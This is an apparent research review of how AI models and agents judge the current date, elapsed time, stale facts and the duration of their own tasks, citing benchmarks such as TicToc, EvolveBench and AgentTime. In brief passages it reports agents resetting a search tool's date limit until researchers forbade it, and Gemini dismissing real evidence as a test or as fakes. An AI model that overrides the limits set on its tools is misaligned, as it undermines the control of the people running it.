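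The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, got access a day early and told the model the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, Gemini, whose training data ended in 2024, accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways in the images.

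Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he switched it on, Gemini looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised, writing that its "internal clock was wrong".

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* give the same account, but it is still one person's account of one conversation. Karpathy didn't respond to TechCrunch's request for further comment. The account does fit the *Ring-0 by Default* experiment, because in both cases the model distrusted a date that someone had typed and accepted one from a tool.

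A search tool doesn't always convince a model that the date it has been given is real. The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from early 2026, quotes Gemini 3.0 Pro's visible reasoning on several questions about current events. The model had search results and a prompt that gave the date as February 12, 2026, but it treated the results as simulated and the date as further evidence of a test. For another question, it considered "a miscalibrated system clock" as an explanation. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, according to the post, so the main drawback was the extra time and tokens it used trying to explain the date.

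One reader of the post suggested that training against malicious instructions might cause this, since attackers often try to convince a model of something strange about its situation. Nobody has tested that explanation. A simpler one is that the context is later than all of the training data, and many training texts that mention a future year really are fiction or forecasts.

Users reported similar problems before and after the Karpathy episode:

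- In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 came across dates from that year and blamed the user's system clock, according to the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*.
- In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gave the current date correctly as April 3, 2025, but wanted to treat events from January and March of that year as future possibilities.
- A user of Antigravity, Google's coding software, found that Gemini had added made-up links to a website. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, the user writes that the model then explained why it thought 2026 hadn't arrived yet. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

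The second of these looks much like the split that van Adrichem and colleagues found, where a single answer gave the right date but used the wrong tense.

Other companies' models can also state the date and then fail to use it. In January 2026, Futurism asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year (*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*). ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both said no at first, then corrected themselves within a few sentences. Claude gave the full date, January 15, 2026, in the same reply. The AI summary in Google's search engine also said no and didn't correct itself, but Gemini 3 answered correctly. These are all single conversations that people shared because they were odd, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

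### Text from the wrong date

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models more systematically. The questions included a date and concerned facts that change over time, such as who leads a country or which team an athlete plays for. In one test, the context included a misleading paragraph. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 came with a paragraph on Donald Trump's election in November 2024. In the reverse case, a question about the end of 2024 came with a paragraph about an earlier office-holder.

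The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the paragraph.

| Model | Question about the past, alone | With later paragraph | Question about end of 2024, alone | With outdated paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
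| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

On average, the models lost 48% of their correct answers when given later paragraphs and 18% when given outdated ones. An agent faces the first problem when it uses today's web pages to investigate an old incident, and the second when it reads a stale page.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the later paragraphs, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 57.3% to 45.9%, and the share of its answers taken from the misleading text rose from 14.6% to 39.6%. A tool that strips the date from a page before passing the page to an agent may therefore cause mistakes even if the text is accurate.

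They also asked questions with impossible dates, such as who was president of the United States in 1712 or 2050, where the correct answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o answered correctly 98% of the time for dates that were too early and 99% of the time for 2050. Llama 3 8B scored 62% and 2%, so it almost always named someone for 2050. Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o, but it could answer only a third of the ordinary dated questions, so it may have just been quick to reply "Unknown". The year 2050 is also an easy case, because a model that assumes it is 2024 can still tell that 2050 is in the future. A date last month would be a better test of whether a model knows the present date.

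Date arithmetic was another weakness. Given two events with their dates, GPT-4o put them in the right order 95% of the time. When it had to work out who held an office a certain number of days after a given date, it scored 45%, rising to 60% when the interval was in years. With a tool that does the arithmetic, like the one in Open WebUI, the model doesn't have to do this step itself.

### Search tools with a date limit

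Agents can also get a wrong picture of the present from a tool that returns only old results. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, gave agents a web search with an adjustable end date. The agents had to restore abstracts of famous scientific papers from 2000 to 2024 after half or three-quarters of the words had been removed. The researchers set the search to end before or after each paper was published, and scored how close the restored abstract was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match.

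The date limit mattered less for better models. On abstracts of 2015 papers with half the words missing, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.66 and 0.78 depending on the limit, GPT-4 Turbo between 0.83 and 0.88, and GPT-4o between 0.91 and 0.93. An abstract with the gaps left in scored 0.66. The test can't show whether the better models were good at finding evidence or remembered the abstracts from training.

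In a second experiment, the agents chose among search tools that each covered one year. Instructions to reason step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for the 2015 papers from 0.78 to 0.86, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.79 to 0.61.

The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published results on either this test or EvolveBench. Both studies used models that are at least a generation old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would make the same mistakes.

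The agents in the study tended to reset the search tool's date setting, so Xian and colleagues had to add an instruction that forbade it. FutureSim's search tool enforces its date limit itself, which is a safer way to simulate a date than relying on an agent to leave the setting alone.

However, no tool can hide what the model learned in training. One abstract was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. The agent could search only pages from before 2008 and found nothing useful. It reasoned that the work wasn't yet known at that date, then filled in the gaps from its training.

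## Do agents take account of time that has passed between messages?

An agent can have a correct timestamp on every message and still report yesterday's stock price as today's. To avoid this, it has to notice how much time has passed, judge whether the earlier information still holds, and act accordingly, for example by fetching the price again. The opposite mistake is to repeat a tool call for something that can't have changed, such as the radius of the Earth. Temporal blindness, as Cheng and colleagues use the term, can cause both mistakes.

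Cheng and colleagues built TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations, to test how well agents avoid these mistakes. They published the final version of the study in July 2026, but the 18 models in it date from 2024 and 2025.

### What the agents had to decide

In each conversation, the agent uses a tool to answer a question. After a gap, the user asks something that the earlier result could answer, and the agent must decide whether to reuse that result or call the tool again. The conversations cover 76 scenarios, from tax rules to intensive-care monitors. Some tools only look things up, while others also change things, for example by booking a parking space.

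In the last question, the user may ask for the same figure again, compare two items that the agent looked up separately, retry a booking that failed because everything was full, or repeat a booking request that already succeeded, as if she had forgotten it. The researchers wrote one example of each kind for each scenario, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from these. They told GPT-4o to avoid words like "still" in the last question, because such words would hint that time had passed. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed unsuitable conversations.

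In the three versions of each conversation, the average gap before the last question depends on how fast the information changes:

| How fast the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (29 scenarios) | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time (25) | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
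| Fast (22) | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

The time gaps between messages are matched to how quickly each topic changes, so an agent can't do well just by always re-checking stock prices and never re-checking baggage rules. It usually doesn't need to re-check a price from three seconds ago, but it may need to re-check a baggage rule from three months ago.

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. They could choose a direct answer (0 points), a tool call (3 points), or an uncertain preference for one or the other (1 or 2 points). The researchers kept only versions that averaged below 0.5 or above 2.5 points. This left 3,016 versions, so the test omits the 46% on which people were unsure or disagreed.

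On this scale, an average below 0.5 means that people wanted a direct answer. One passage in the study reverses the labels, which is almost certainly a mistake because it contradicts both the scale and an appendix. The same passage lists 1,112 versions where people wanted a tool call and 1,904 where they wanted a direct answer, and these numbers could be reversed too.

The judges had an advantage over the models because they saw all three gaps for a conversation together, which drew their attention to the time. A model saw only one version at a time. The researchers discarded surveys from people who repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but not after a longer one. The judgements are a reasonable standard for what an agent should do, but they don't show that people would notice the gap without help.

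### Why an agent that always checks scores 50%

Cheng and colleagues score each model by its normalized alignment rate. This is the average of two percentages: how often the model calls a tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answers directly when people wanted a direct answer. If *a* is the share of tool calls in the first group and *b* is the share in the second, then

normalized alignment rate = (a + (100% − b)) / 2 = 50% + (a − b) / 2.

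An agent that always calls the tool is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so it scores 50%. The table shows this agent and some other made-up ones.

| Agent | Calls when people wanted one (a) | Calls when people didn't (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls the tool | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Never calls it | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Discriminates somewhat | 70% | 40% | 65% |
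| Always agrees with people | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, with the published group sizes, an agent that ignored timestamps and never called a tool would be right 63% of the time.

The score treats a missed call and an unnecessary one as equally bad, though in practice their consequences can be very different. Looking up a stock price again may take a second, while using an old price could lose the user money. For lookups, the 50% score therefore understates how safe an agent that always checks is. But if the user repeats a booking request that has already succeeded, an unnecessary call could book the room twice.

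### Results with and without timestamps

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which by the formula means its rate of tool calls differed by only a little over ten percentage points between the two groups. Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called a tool almost every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly answered directly.

With timestamps, the OpenAI models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models made more calls both when people wanted them and when they didn't, so much of the change was a general increase in checking. A model that used the timestamps well would have made more calls in the first case and fewer in the second.

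The researchers also tested a prefix that stated the elapsed time, for example `[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z; 2 minutes passed]`. Most models did no better than with the timestamp alone, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points, so trouble subtracting timestamps doesn't explain the low scores. The models still had to judge whether two minutes was long enough for the information to change.

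Models also called tools more often, on average, in conversations of 13 or more turns than in those of seven or fewer, with or without timestamps. This remained true among conversations with similar time gaps. The models may have been using the number of turns to estimate how old a result was, but turns, like tokens, are a poor guide to elapsed time.

Reasoning before answering made little difference for the Qwen3 models. They mentioned timestamps in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their reasoning traces, depending on model size, and used words about time, such as "hour" or "date", in 9% to 16%. The low scores suggest that these models mostly didn't use the timestamps, though a model can use one without mentioning it.

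Smaller models also contradicted their own reasoning more often. In a quarter of its responses, Qwen3 1.7B decided in its reasoning to answer directly and then called a tool. These reversals caused 61% of its unnecessary calls. The three largest Qwen3 models did this in 2% of responses or fewer.

### Reminders, rules and training

The simplest remedy is to remind the agent. Cheng and colleagues added two sentences to the system prompt, warning the model that the environment may change and telling it to be aware of the elapsed time. This had little or no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to repeat a call substantially raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but did little for most other models.

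Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which gives a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They also required a larger margin between the two where the human judges agreed more strongly:

margin = |average points − 1.5|.

If all the judges chose a tool call, the average is 3 and the margin is 1.5. If they were evenly split, the margin is zero, so the training doesn't push the model far in either direction.

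The researchers trained five models, each with at most eight billion parameters, on 50 of the scenarios. All five improved greatly on the other 26, so they can't simply have memorized which topics need a new call. But the training and test conversations use the same kinds of question and the same ranges of gaps (one to six seconds, minutes, hours, days or months), so a gap of two weeks, for example, never occurs. The gains may be smaller in real conversations, which are less regular.

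*ChronoState* also shows that a small model can learn to act on elapsed time. After training with timestamps in the prompt, a three-billion-parameter model chose the right action in 98.9% of cases. That task was easier than TicToc because the prompt describes what the time affects, such as a cache that expires after a certain period. The model has to compare two durations, whereas a TicToc agent has to judge how quickly the information goes out of date.

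When the same model received the time outside the prompt, it scored 93%. Its accuracy fell to 55% without the time and to 33% when the experimenters shuffled the times between examples, so it relied on the supplied time even when that time was wrong. It scored only 51% on decisions about quotas that reset, a type left out of training.

*TIME* trained Qwen3 models on conversations with time tags and silent gaps. The last stage used only 128 conversations, chosen to be as varied as possible. The models were then tested on TIMEBench, a set of 77 dialogue scenarios, including some in which the user returns after a long silence. The trained models did better than the originals and used about a tenth as many reasoning tokens.

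### An appointment that has passed

TicToc measures whether an agent fetches information again. Su and colleagues test an agent's advice after a scheduled event has passed, such as the check-up booked for May 6 in their example.

All the conversations are synthetic and in Chinese. They start on March 1, 2026, and concern events such as visa interviews, thesis defences and kindergarten admissions. The agent gets the booking, notes on how to prepare, an unrelated invitation, and an earlier plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The user then asks how to plan her evening when a virtual clock reads either one day before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it.

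After the appointment, the agent shouldn't tell her to prepare for it. It also shouldn't assume that she attended, because the records don't contain the outcome. An acceptable answer could suggest a quiet evening and ask what happened with the appointment.

Su and colleagues collected 940 responses from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus. The first four show their reasoning. The table gives the number of responses that treated a past event as still to come. It leaves out responses that the automated judge couldn't clearly classify.

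| Model | Clock tool only | Date in the request | Completed clock call inserted | Comparison of dates inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
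| All | 73 of 124 | 32 of 132 | 48 of 188 | 0 of 189 |

The four reasoning models called the clock mostly when they needed it. They called it in 157 of 168 cases when the request didn't include the date, but made only 30 calls in 168 cases when it did. The need for the date may have been easy to recognize because the user's question is about "tonight". The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock once in 42 cases and never after the event.

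Su and colleagues also examined 346 reasoning traces from the reasoning models, all from cases where the model had the date from either the clock or the request. In 342 of them, the model wrote that the scheduled date had passed.

Yet in 116 of the 346 cases, the model noted that the event was over and then gave advice as if it were still to come. For example, on June 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the May 6 check-up was a month ago, then told the user to write down the appointment time, check her name and ID number, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. With the same records and clock reading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event she meant.

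A longer gap between messages didn't help. When Su and colleagues inserted a completed clock call, 18 of 93 responses after a 30-day gap treated the event as upcoming, compared with 30 of 93 after a 120-day gap.

### Why did stating the comparison work?

In 118 matched pairs of responses, putting the date in the request reduced errors from 71 to 28. Much of this reduction came from qwen3-vl-plus, which made 25 errors without the date and one with it. This model rarely looked up the time, so it benefited most from being given the date. The four reasoning models' errors fell from 46 to 27 in 92 pairs. These models had usually fetched the date anyway, so the main change for them was where it appeared.

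Su and colleagues inserted a comparison that gave the current date, the event's date and whether the event had passed, which reduced the errors from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. They conclude that the main difficulty is working out the event's status from the dates. Two of their results count against this explanation. In nearly every trace, the reasoning models had already worked out that the date had passed. And when the user asked for advice as of a named date after the event, without stating the comparison, none of 69 responses treated the event as upcoming.

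A better explanation is that the models had the right conclusion but didn't give it enough weight when writing the answer. Both the inserted comparison and the named date made the time prominent in the task. Su and colleagues also suggest, without testing either idea, that the models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old plan as if the user had just written them, or reused the old plan because it was the most concrete advice available.

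The inserted comparison didn't solve the whole problem. In 102 of 189 responses, the model used words associated with completion, which could mean it assumed the user had attended. The count is an upper limit on such assumptions, because the word search also counts cautious phrases such as "if you have completed it".

### How far the appointment result generalizes

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B account for 111 of the 116 cases, in 175 traces (63%). The other two reasoning models account for the remaining 5, in 171 traces (3%). The overall rate of about one in three therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such errors, so the problem isn't inevitable for language models. The study includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

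The wording of the test may also have raised the error rate. Every conversation contains the old plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow, and every user asks about tonight. Reusing the plan is still a mistake, but real records won't always contain an old plan that matches the new question so closely. Agents may also behave differently in other languages or in conversations that real users wrote.

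The automated scoring is less of a concern. The main judge, GLM-5.3-flash, wasn't shown how the agent had received the date. A second model gave the same answer in 366 of 379 cases on whether a response treated the event as upcoming. The two models could still make the same mistakes, and people didn't check a comparable set. The "upcoming" label also covers reminders and reassurance, so it doesn't always mean the agent gave a full list of preparations.

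When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of the cases, only 35 got the same label every time. So one conversation with an agent is weak evidence of whether it will make this error.

### Noticing the time and using it

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether models notice the time. In TicToc, Qwen3 rarely mentioned it, while the reasoning models in the appointment study nearly always did. Differences between the tasks could explain this. An appointment's date is an obvious thing to compare with the current date, but a hotel price has no expiry date, and TicToc's timestamps are only prefixes on messages about something else. The studies also have no models in common, and TicToc's traces come from older models with at most 32 billion parameters.

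The studies do agree that giving a model the time isn't enough. In TicToc, every message had a timestamp, but many models improved little even when they were also given the elapsed time. The appointment study shows that a model can state the correct conclusion and still give the wrong advice. A test that checks only clock calls or reasoning would miss this. According to Su and colleagues, TIMEBench gives credit if a model shows awareness of the time in either its reasoning or its reply, so some of the 116 cases might pass.

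### When a new fact replaces an old one

The appointment study changes only the date, whereas most tests of outdated memories add a newer fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the user never states outright. For example, a user says that she cycles to work every day, and months later she mentions that she has broken her leg. If she then asks for a commute plan, the agent should infer that cycling is no longer suitable.

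*STALE* has 400 scenarios with three questions each. The first question asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as the commute plan, that mentions neither fact. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over two kinds of scenario. In one kind, the new fact concerns the same subject as the old one, and in the other, it affects the old fact indirectly.

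| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem (memory software) with GPT-4o mini | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem (memory software) with GPT-4o mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but mostly went along with users who assumed it was still true. Similarly, models in the appointment study recognized that a date had passed but didn't use that in their advice.

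Finding the new fact is only part of the problem. On direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 56% of those answers were still wrong. On questions with a false assumption, 99% were wrong. When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, decides whether an old memory is still valid, before anyone asks about it. This helped most with false assumptions, but on ordinary requests CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without memory software.

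Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in her boot, and the agent is expected to conclude that she no longer lives there, but she could be travelling. Such cases may make the models look worse than they are, although people checked all the scenarios.

Agents also make mistakes when users state a change explicitly. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built 234 scenarios in which people revise facts and decisions over many sessions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer in 20.5% of cases. The researchers' method, which marks replaced facts and withholds them from the model, scored 36.3%.

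These scenarios are designed to make systems fail if they rely on the most recent or most frequent statement, so the low scores don't reflect everyday use. On an older memory test, with all the necessary evidence in the context, the same model failed only 36 of 306 questions. Model judges attributed 16 of the failures to outdated or incomplete information. Some of the new scenarios also check for the opposite error, where the agent discards an old answer that is still correct, similar to an unnecessary tool call in TicToc.

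In a smaller experiment, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the outdated fact by giving two models four numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. Whenever either model was wrong, it gave the outdated answer.

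However, the outdated statements often match what the models learned in training, while the newer ones are invented. In one case, the outdated statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the writer of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. The models may have preferred the true answer to the newer one, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the statements' age.

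Showing dates can help with this kind of conflict. *StaleBench* (2026) compared memory methods that ranked the same current fact first for every question. Without visible dates, their final answers still differed in accuracy by 29.5 percentage points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. The accuracy of methods that leave old facts in the context depends on the order of the facts and whether the prompt shows the year.

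*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and Li, 2026) tested four memory systems on questions whose answers follow from several earlier events, such as which conditions for a task still hold. When the model got all the relevant events, it answered 96% of the questions correctly. Most failures occurred because the memory system had stored the necessary information but didn't retrieve it.

Memory software that retires a fact only when a later message contradicts it would never retire the May 6 check-up, because no such message arrives. It would have to store the event's date, compare it with the clock when the user returns, and put the result in the context, as Su and colleagues did in their comparison condition. Stock prices and hotel rooms are harder to handle this way, because someone first has to decide how long the information stays valid.

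## Can agents tell how long their own work takes?

Agents also have to judge how long their own work takes. They have to predict this when a user asks whether they can finish a report before a meeting in half an hour, and estimate it in retrospect when she asks how long the job took.

An agent should find it easier to estimate how long a task took than to predict how long it will take. Before the task, the context contains little more than the request, so the agent has to guess how many steps it will need, how fast the model will write and how long the tools will run. Afterwards, it has a transcript of its messages, tool calls and results, which may include durations and timestamps.

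### How to measure a typical miss

Averaging the ratio of forecast to runtime can hide an agent's errors, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Suppose an agent forecasts 20 minutes for one task and 5 minutes for another, and each takes 10. Both forecasts are off by a factor of 2, with ratios of 2 and 0.5. Their geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, the same as for two perfect forecasts. The ordinary mean is 1.25, which also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

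In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoid this by making every ratio at least 1 before they average. For an estimate E and an actual runtime T, the miss is

m = the larger of E/T and T/E,

and the deviation over n tasks is the geometric mean of the misses:

deviation = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n).

In the example, this gives √(2 × 2) = 2. A perfect set of estimates scores 1. The deviation doesn't show whether the estimates were too long or too short, so the plain ratio is still useful alongside it.

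Very short tasks can dominate the result because the measure uses the ratio of estimated to actual time, not the difference in minutes. AgentTime collects estimates in minutes, so an agent may round a 10-second run up to one minute. That estimate is only 50 seconds too long, but it is six times the actual time.

### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi asked four models to forecast how long they would take to do each of 68 short tasks, from writing "hello world" to building a program that matches text patterns. The tasks took the commercial models between 1 and 90 seconds. Each model forecast the number of seconds and then did the task, which was timed from the request to the end of the response.

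| Model | Median of forecast ÷ runtime | Mean of forecast ÷ runtime | Correlation with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3 7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | Not significant |

The study's main result, that forecasts were four to seven times too long, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The median forecasts of the two open models were too short. Their mean ratios of forecast to actual runtime were still above 1, because a few very long forecasts raised the mean. OLMo3's mean ratio was 1.48, even though at least half of its forecasts were at most slightly more than half the actual runtime.

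The correlations show that GPT-5 and GPT-4o had some idea of which tasks take longer. Models also did almost perfectly when Garikaparthi showed them two random tasks and asked which would take longer, but in many of those pairs one task took two to four times as long as the other. He therefore chose 26 pairs that were harder to compare. In 11 of them, the task that sounds harder is faster. For example, coding a small cache, which he labelled hard, took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1 seconds.

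GPT-5 picked the right task in only 2 of these 11 pairs. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that the model judges duration by how difficult a task sounds. That is plausible, but 11 pairs is a small sample, and the other three models got five or six right, about what guessing would give. If all four models were guessing, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least one would score 2 or less. Some of the pairs were also nearly tied, such as one with times of 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

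GPT-5's forecasts came closer to its runtimes when it reasoned more. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the lowest effort setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the runtimes getting longer, which brought them closer to the forecasts. Feedback may have helped more. After he told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the five tasks after the feedback were different from the five before it and may just have been easier to forecast.

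### Forecasts for 222 agent tasks

AgentTime's forecasting experiment uses longer and more varied work. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include science questions, office work, programming and AI research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in Codex. In one session, each agent forecast how long a task would take, and in another it did the task with no time limit.

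| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Forecast ÷ runtime (geometric mean) | 1.3 | 1.4 | About 3 |
| Deviation | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Fable's forecasts are on average only 30% too long, but they typically miss by a factor of 2.6 in either direction. A task it expects to take 15 minutes might therefore take about 6 minutes or about 39, so a user with a meeting in half an hour can't rely on the forecast.

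Much of Sol's error is a consistent overestimate, which a scaffold could correct. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would cut its deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help Fable or Astra, because their forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

The researchers also measured how strongly the forecasts respond to the length of the task. They fitted the line

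log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime).

A slope β of 1 means that a task that takes ten times longer gets a forecast ten times longer, while a slope of 0 means that every task gets about the same forecast. The slope was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so all three agents distinguished short tasks from long ones fairly well.

Older agents did much worse in a preliminary study. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to forecast how long their work would take in the first line of their output, then rebuild a program from ProgramBench. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program. The slopes of their forecasts were 0.24 and 0.19, so a task ten times longer raised the forecast by a factor of only 1.7 or 1.5.

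Opus still appeared accurate, with 64% of its forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. This was because Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, close to its usual forecast, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. On the runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as bad as GPT-5.5's.

The higher slopes in the main experiment don't prove that newer models are better forecasters. ProgramBench tasks all look alike, whereas AgentTime mixes quiz questions with research projects that take hours. An agent can get a good slope on such a mixture by recognizing what kind of task it has.

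More information about a task didn't reliably help either. In another preliminary study, Opus 5 and Sol forecast how long ProgramBench tasks would take, first from the description alone, then with the program's documentation, and then after trying out the program in a sandbox. Their forecasts didn't get more accurate, and Sol predicted longer times.

Some of the deviation comes from variation in runtime rather than poor estimates, since runtime depends on how busy the model provider's servers are and on which approach the agent happens to take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task only once without a time limit, so it is unclear how far off even an ideal forecast would have been.

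### Whose time does a forecast describe?

The blog post *coding agents sense of time* collects some users' reports of much larger misses. In one, Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. In another, it estimated six to eight hours for a project phase that it finished in about ten minutes, so the estimate was roughly 40 times too long. People share such stories because the errors are extreme, so the stories don't show what a typical estimate looks like.

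The post's explanation is that nearly all descriptions of software work in training data come from people and are about how fast people work. If that were the whole explanation, a model would give the same forecast for itself as for a person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 sessions by asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

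Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, forecast that the human would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long. Small changes of wording, such as replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the forecasts by about 10%. Fable forecast that rewriting LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take it eight hours and would take a person 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work.

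The models do allow for their own speed, but how much depends on the task. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but both predicted that they would be about ten times faster on long ones. Both also predicted that people would be quicker at operating a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The lack of an allowance on short tasks would help explain why forecasts for those tasks were the most exaggerated in the same preliminary work. In the anecdotes about weeks and hours, it isn't clear whether the model was estimating its own work or a developer's.

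### Judging duration from text and timestamps

At a steady speed, a longer text takes longer to write. Wang and colleagues' Token-Time Hypothesis is that models use this connection to estimate duration. The researchers tested it by showing six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asking which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models were judging text that other models had written, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they can tell how long their own work takes.

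In the first three conditions, the prompt said that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, so the longer reply was always the right answer. Some prompts added a hint that time is proportional to the number of tokens, and others gave the token counts. In the other three conditions, the replies had timestamps that either agreed with their lengths or conflicted with them, showing that the longer reply took less time. The models were supposed to follow the timestamps in both cases, since a server can produce a long reply quickly.

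The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small model, a large one and one trained to reason at length before answering.

| Information in the prompt | Right answer | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Longer reply | 66.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Hint about tokens and time | Longer reply | 71.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| Token counts | Longer reply | 92.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
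| Consistent timestamps | Longer reply | 80.9 | 93.5 | 99.3 |
| Misleading timestamps | Shorter reply | 26.8 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Misleading timestamps and token counts | Shorter reply | 12.9 | 40.1 | 99.1 |

A model that ignored timestamps and always chose the longer text would score 100% in the first four rows and 0% in the last two. Qwen2.5 7B comes fairly close to this pattern, so its good score with consistent timestamps is little evidence that it used them.

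Llama 3.3 70B used the timestamps, but not reliably. When the prompt gave both misleading timestamps and token counts, it cited time in 93% of its explanations but was right in only 43% of those cases. QwQ and the other reasoning model in the study almost always followed the timestamps, and the latter scored 94% or more in both misleading conditions.

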